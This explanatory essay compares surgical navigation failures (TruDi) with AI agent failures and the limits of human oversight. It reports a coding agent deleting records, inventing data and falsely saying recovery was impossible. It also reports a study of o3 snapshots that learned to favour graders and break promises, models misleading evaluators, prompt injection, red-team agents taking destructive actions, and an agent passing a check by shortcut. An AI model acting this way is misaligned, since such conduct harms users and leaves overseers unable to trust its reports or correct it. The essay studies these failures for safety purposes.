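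The study's 80% is also unrelated to the 80% in Fernihough's lawsuit. The study's figure is how often the error was below 1 mm, while the lawsuit's is an alleged development goal for unspecified new features.

### Why counting reports cannot settle the cause

Eight reports in about three years, followed by at least 100 in about four, is roughly a ninefold increase in the yearly rate. The expected number of reports is

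*operations × chance of a problem per operation × chance that someone reports it*

and the FDA's figures do not separate these factors. If surgeons performed three times as many operations with TruDi each year, and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the system were exactly as safe as before.

Use of TruDi probably increased after its launch in 2018. The operations may also have become riskier. The original system was for sinus procedures, but in January 2020 the FDA cleared the second version for surgery at the base of the skull as well. There seems to be no public count of TruDi operations, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate per operation.

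Reporting may have changed too. Manufacturers must report the serious problems they learn of, but reports from individual surgeons are voluntary. The 2023 recall notice asked customers to report any problems with the curette, which could have added to the count. The 2026 articles about the lawsuits could not have, because the count ends in 2025. The FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one event, that reports often lack detail, and that they cannot establish blame on their own.

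A report about a device that uses AI does not necessarily concern the AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and only about 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Short reports may leave out a software fault, so the number of reports involving software could be higher.

The AI may still have caused harm, and an increase this large justifies an investigation. Integra says there is no credible evidence of a causal link, but that does not show there is no link. Ralph and Fernihough cannot prove their case in public without the missing data, and the company would need the same data to disprove it.

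### Failures that look alike afterwards

Even a detailed report of one injury may fit several explanations. ENTtoday's *here are some new advances in sinus navigation systems* (2022) describes surgeons registering sinus patients by tracing the contours of the face. A poor tracing misaligns the whole scan from the start, and a forehead tracker that slips misaligns it partway through the operation. In either case, the surgeon may damage a structure that appeared to be some distance away.

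| Possible failure | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Poor registration | The saved contour points fit the scan badly, or known landmarks were displaced from the start |
| Forehead tracker moved | Landmarks matched at first, then shifted together |
| Wrong tip position for one instrument | The same instrument and software repeat the error on a test model |
| Artery labelled wrongly or not at all | The saved labels differ from an expert's outline on the same scan |
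| Surgeon error with a correct display | The log shows the tip at the artery when the injury occurred |

Dean's reported unawareness that he was near the carotid artery is compatible with every row of the table. The screen may have shown the instrument in the wrong place. It may have shown the right place while he was watching the endoscope, or shown the tip correctly without indicating the artery.

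### Evidence that could identify the cause

To separate these explanations, investigators would need the scan from before the operation, the saved registration, a log of displayed positions with times, the endoscope video, the exact software version and a scan taken afterwards. They would align the skull in the two scans and find the injured spot on the first scan. The video would show when the injury happened, and the log would show where the system had displayed the tip at that moment. The comparison is then

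*navigation error = displayed tip position − position of the injury*

A difference of 8 mm would be strong evidence of a false display in a system that is usually accurate to within 1 or 2 mm. A difference near zero would suggest that the problem lay with the labels, the alerts or the surgeon. The method has limits, because damage to an artery can extend over several millimetres and an inflated balloon presses on tissue beside the tracked tip.

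This would establish whether navigation failed, but not whether machine learning was responsible. To test that, investigators could run the saved data through the software with and without the 2021 features. If the tip appeared in the same place both times, the features had not moved it. If the version with the features drew the artery in the wrong place, the labelling may have contributed, and the video might show whether the surgeon relied on that labelling.

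Some of these records may not exist. The second version of TruDi did not support archiving patient data. The third version did, but the FDA cleared it in July 2023, two months after Fernihough's operation. The Houston study shows that version 2.3 did keep a case log, so a record of the displayed positions may still exist for one or both operations. No such record is public.

### Incident reports and recalls for AI agents

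No regulator seems to collect reports of ordinary AI agent failures as the FDA does for devices. The public databases depend largely on the press and on users who describe their own losses, as Grigorev did after his course platform was deleted. The AI Incident Database added Ralph's case in March 2026 and Fernihough's in June, about three to four years after the operations. Its entry on Fernihough, *Incident 1528* (2026), lists two news articles, but the second relays the Reuters investigation, so it adds little evidence. Such databases can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is.

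Some laws require reports of the most serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a deleted database. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition includes serious harm to property, which could cover a large loss of data. But this duty falls on the model's provider, which may never learn what the model did on a customer's computer.

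Investigators of an agent's error would need much the same evidence as investigators of a surgical injury.

| Question | TruDi operation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What was running? | Software version and instrument | Model version, surrounding software and settings |
| What did the system take to be true? | Scan, labels and saved registration | The full context at the time of the action |
| What did the supervisor see? | Displayed position and alerts | Trace and approval requests |
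| What actually happened? | Video and a scan afterwards | Server logs and copies of files before and after |

This evidence could be much better for agents. The software around a coding agent often records every command and its result, and a copy of the files can be exact, whereas a scan of an injured artery needs interpretation. But retention varies between products and users. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but an ordinary coding agent would not normally be classed as high-risk. An agent that can delete files may also be able to delete its own log, so the log should be stored somewhere the agent cannot write.

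Rerunning the event is harder with an agent than with navigation software, which should calculate the same position from the same data every time. A language model can respond differently to identical input, and its provider may have since withdrawn the version involved. Investigators would have to repeat the task many times, because a single successful rerun would prove very little. If an agent made the fatal deletion in 40 of 100 runs with an outdated file in its context and in two of 100 with the correct file, the outdated file probably contributed.

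A fault can be faster to correct in an agent than in a device. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, while each hospital had to install TruDi's new version. If the model's weights are public, however, the developer cannot replace the copies that other people run. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But replacing a model without telling users gives them less information than the FDA's notice, which named the faulty versions, the affected instrument and the possible injuries. If an agent has damaged files without its user noticing, the user needs that kind of information to know which past work to check.

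The TruDi reports lack a count of operations. The equivalent gap for AI agents should be the easiest to close, because companies that host agents already record sessions and tool calls, as Anthropic's studies of its own users show. If they published those counts for each version, along with the number of serious failures they had confirmed, outsiders could see whether an update had made an agent more dangerous. Unreported failures would still be missing, but outsiders could tell a change in the failure rate from a change in the number of users.

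## Where the comparison between surgery and AI agents fails

Investigators can ask much the same questions about a navigation error and an agent's error, but some differences affect every comparison. Agents are harder to supervise in some ways because they write their own reports, work faster than people can read, sometimes have more knowledge than their supervisors, read text that strangers wrote and divide tasks among themselves. However, people can pause, copy, rerun and often undo an agent's work, which makes supervision easier, and a surgeon can do little of this with an operation.

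### Agents write the account of their own work

A navigation system displays a position and sometimes an error in millimetres. Both can mislead, but the software calculates them by a fixed procedure, and nobody trained it on whether surgeons liked the result. An agent writes its report in ordinary language and selects what to mention. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case of an investor who was building software with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up four thousand user records. When the investor asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent wrongly said it could not.

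Such an answer may be an honest mistake, made because the model had no better information, but training can also cause it. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model may come to pursue high scores instead of the result its developers intended, which is called reward-seeking. Ordinary tests rarely expose it, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended result.

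Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred option A and another party, such as users or the company's leadership, that preferred option B. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. They then calculated

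*gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B*

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The opposing party matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume users like it too, and follow the preference to please them.

The team applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

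Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
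| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late snapshot was honest depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. However, these snapshots were not the released product, and the trend was weaker in some coding tests. The documents may also have influenced the models in unintended ways, since both versions of the documents made the early snapshot break its promise less often than before. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but it does not show how often released agents misreport their work.

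Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that some AI models have deliberately misled the people or software evaluating them. A surgical navigation system uses the same calculation on a patient as on a test model, whether or not anyone is checking. If an agent can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well afterwards.

### One supervisor and many fast agents

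A surgeon supervises one operation at a time, and the instrument moves no faster than the hand or robot arm holding it. Programmers increasingly supervise work they could not have produced in the same time. Anthropic is an extreme example. According to its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September, while engineers increasingly "direct and review".

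The prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of generated code that went into use without human changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the increase at eightfold for the typical engineer in the second quarter, and warned that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the growth between the quarters is uncertain. The amount of code still matters to a reviewer, even if much of it has little value, because someone has to read it to find that out.

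Suppose an engineer produced 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and can carefully review 300 lines an hour.

| Code per day | Time to review all of it |
|---|---|
| 100 lines (2024) | 20 minutes |
| 800 lines (8 times as much) | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 4,500 lines (45 times as much) | 15 hours |

Careful review takes a third of a working day at eight times the output, but at 45 times it takes more than a full working day, so the engineer has to skim, sample or leave the reading to software. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that when output had only tripled, many changes were already getting a quick skim instead of a close reading.

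Small tasks can also produce more text than anyone wants to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to name the easternmost and westernmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. A person would need about half an hour to read it and check an answer of two names.

A supervisor doesn't have to keep up with an AI agent if nothing the agent does takes effect until someone has reviewed it. The work can wait in a queue for a week, which is longer than a surgeon can stop to think during an operation. Waiting is safe, but it gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

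### When the agent knows more than the supervisor

A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy comes from outside the navigation system, so the surgeon can use it to check the display. If the screen shows the instrument's tip in the eye while the surgeon is looking at the back of the sinus, the screen is wrong. But a supervisor's objection to an AI agent is weaker evidence that the agent is wrong if the agent is better at the task than the supervisor.

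Take a yes-or-no question that the supervisor answers correctly with probability *a* and the system with probability *b*, and assume that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the supervisor is right is

*a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]*

When a surgeon who is right 95% of the time disagrees with a display that is right 90% of the time, the surgeon will be right in 68% of cases. When a supervisor who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an agent that is right 90% of the time, the supervisor will be right in only 21% of cases, so overruling the agent every time would make the results worse. But a disagreement still raises the chance that the agent is wrong from 10% to 21%, so the sensible response is to look for more evidence before deciding.

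Some supervisors may already be in this position. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The results show that models could often suggest something better at the points where researchers needed help, but not that the models had better judgement in general, since Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor and a model did the judging.

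A supervisor may also be unable to follow the work because it involves too much unfamiliar material. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody can check work like that by redoing it, although counting the remaining errors is a good test of whether it succeeded.

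Simple knowledge can still expose a mistake in a complicated analysis. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory that tests agents on analyzing fruit fly videos. Before trusting a classification of leg movements, the lead researcher looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The plot works like a landmark in surgery because the researcher knows what it should look like without asking the agent.

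Checking a plot, like checking a surgical landmark, can miss an error. Python numbers the first item in a list as zero, while MATLAB, another programming language used for analysis, starts at one. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look right because its lines still alternate.

### Text written to mislead the agent

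Errors in surgical navigation happen by accident. Tissue moves and markers slip, but nobody is trying to deceive the system, and these errors do not adapt to the surgeon's precautions. An AI agent can also be misled deliberately. When it reads websites, emails and shared files, it may come across text that someone wrote to make it do something its user never asked for, which is called prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same context, and may treat a sentence in the page as an instruction.

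An error rate is a less reliable guide to risk when someone can cause the errors deliberately. If a navigation system is badly wrong in one operation in 1,000, a surgeon can use that rate as a rough estimate of the risk in the next operation. An agent that mishandles one web page in 1,000 may be reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for the kind of page it mishandles and send that page to thousands of agents.

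Evidence from live tests is limited but concerning. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise by Shapira and others in which researchers spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave in a working environment. The agents complied with requests they should have refused, and some took destructive actions. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the exercise cannot show how often agents usually fail.

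An agent that reads misleading text may follow the false instruction in it and then report the action as a normal part of the task, since nothing in its context marks the instruction as hostile. A supervisor who reads only the report may have no reason to suspect an attack. Limiting what the agent can access helps even if neither the agent nor its supervisor notices the attack, because an agent without access to the customer database, for example, cannot send it to anyone.

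### Teams of agents and a missing sense of ownership

When several agents share a task, each may do its part properly without any of them checking the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues measured this with models from Anthropic. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents received 400 patient records to develop the program, and the researchers tested the finished version on another 100, including 28 patients with sepsis.

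The task required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating just 27 of 100 patients and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings, and the task description stated that a missed case would be fatal.

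In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all based on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

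To find the cause, another model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The researchers then compared configurations again while holding these behaviours constant. If the behaviours explain a configuration's advantage over the ordinary team, that advantage should shrink.

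| Configuration | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | The same, holding testing, discovery and fixing constant |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with a safety lead and the document | 32 points | 12 points |

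The single agent's advantage nearly disappears, which supports the explanation that responsibility was spread too thinly. The analysis can't prove this, because nobody randomly assigned runs to include testing or fixing. The model that read the records also had access to each program's performance, which may have biased its judgement despite instructions to rely on quoted evidence. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the difference much less well.

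The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. This helped in most cases, but unevenly. The document, in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work, seems to work differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Combining the two was the most reliable arrangement, but it still left a gap of 8 points with one model in the recommender task.

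Several obvious remedies did not close the gap on the sepsis task: telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, sending all concerns to the manager, and having other agents review the work, even with instructions to consider the safety of the complete system.

An operating team divides its work too, but its members usually know their roles before the patient arrives. The surgeon is responsible for where the instrument goes, the anaesthetist for the patient's breathing and circulation, and a nurse for the count of swabs and instruments. They bring these roles, and the training and authority to carry them out, from one operation to the next. The manager agent made a new division of the work for each run, and nobody was responsible for how the parts fitted together unless someone had assigned that job.

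Surgical teams still have the problem even though their roles are fixed. The leader of the Houston study noted that the least experienced person in the room often registers the patient in sinus operations. Everyone then depends on the result. But a hospital needs time and staff to reorganise an operating team, while the user of an agent team can appoint a safety lead with a few sentences and test whether the change helped before relying on it.

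### What people can do with agents but not with patients

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model, from the same starting point. No surgeon can repeat an operation 30 times on the same patient with different teams. By repeating runs, the researchers could measure the worst results as well as the average, and the arrangements that worked on average also improved the worst tenth of runs. But 30 runs can still miss a rare failure. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be almost 10% (at 95% confidence).

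Researchers can also copy the agent and change one thing about it, whereas a hospital cannot make two copies of a surgeon with opposite ideas about what the inspector wants. The experiment on o3 depended on comparing two copies that differed only in the documents they had read.

An AI agent can work on copies in a sealed-off environment, called a sandbox, so that its mistakes do not reach the real files. A user can then inspect the finished work before any of it leaves the sandbox, whereas surgeons can practise on simulators and cadavers but eventually have to operate on the patient. Pausing an agent usually does no harm, and backups can restore what it deleted, provided that it could not delete the backups too.

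Complete logs allow people to test a new safeguard on old mistakes. Anthropic did this with an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes to its code. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai, before they reached users. A navigation manufacturer could similarly replay the positions recorded during past operations through a new alarm, but only if the hospital had kept them. Even then, the recording would not show how the surgeon would have responded to the alarm.

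Automatic monitors can also examine every action without getting tired, so they partly help with the volume of work. But they may share some of the agent's blind spots if they use a similar model.

Most of these advantages end when the agent's work affects someone else.

| Action | What the user can recover | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | The earlier version, if a copy exists | Work that others based on the wrong version |
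| Deleting a database | The contents at the last backup | Later entries and the time offline |
| Sending a message | Perhaps nothing, apart from sending a correction | The recipient has read it or acted on it |
| Making a payment | The money, if the bank or recipient cooperates | Fees, delay or the whole loss |
| Leaking private data | Control over future access | Copies that other people hold |

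A sandbox can still help with the last three if it holds back outgoing actions. An agent can write an email without being able to send it, or prepare a payment that takes effect only after a person confirms the amount and the recipient. Once the action has gone out, the user is more like a surgeon who has cut an artery and can only limit the damage.

Undoing an error also requires someone to notice it. If an agent's code has miscalculated invoices for three months, restoring the old code takes minutes, but customers have already paid the wrong amounts. An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible, as in the Replit case, where it told the investor that his data could not be recovered. The data was recoverable, but a user who believed the agent would have lost it. This is a reason to check whether a backup exists before the work begins, and without asking the agent.

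### Whether human review can carry the load

These differences have led to a dispute about how much to expect of the person who supervises an agent. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to do the job. They say oversight requires knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Builders tend to provide the last, since a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, but the button is of little use without enough information to tell when to press it.

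Their best example comes from a fruit fly laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its result.

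Careful human review worked in that case, but the reviewers were specialists studying how agents fail, while most users have other work to do. Passi and Singh expect that as agents improve, failures will become less frequent but harder to notice, because people become complacent. They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little control over.

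They consider human oversight permanently necessary, but they want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share the burden. Builders should let a user click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Organisations should decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or require it to repeat the work, and give those people time and training. Organisations should also make access to the logs a condition of buying the system.

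Others have raised similar doubts about the law. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, accepts human oversight as a necessary safeguard but argues that the European Union's AI Act makes doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and access to information. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions why keeping a human in the loop has become the default in rules for the US government.

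Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Passi and Singh. The best support for the opposing view, that better tools and training can make review work, comes from software companies' results. Anthropic reports that the share of proposed code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its automated review tool. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* adds that the tool found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change. Developers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, and a developer still decides whether to accept the change.

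These are large improvements, although the company that reported them sells the tool. More comments do not necessarily mean fewer bugs in the finished product, and the 1% includes only findings that someone marked as wrong. The test on past incidents is more informative because it used bugs that had caused real problems. It implies that the tool would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

There is less evidence that training helps. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did better in their second round, after seeing their first results, but still missed almost half of the hidden defects on short tasks with nothing else competing for their time. Most supervisors rarely get such feedback on what they missed.

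Both sides keep a person in charge of important decisions and want better tools, but they disagree about whether a person with those tools can remain the main safeguard. The evidence on this point favours Passi and Singh. An automated reviewer can reduce thousands of lines of code to a list of seven or eight problems, but the developer still has to read the code to find any bugs missing from the list. The tool's success also depends on decisions that no single reviewer makes, such as running it on every change and paying for it.

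Surgery has never relied on the surgeon's vigilance alone either. A surgeon who noticed the TruDi curette's false position could have protected one patient, but dealing with the other 140 systems required a recall.
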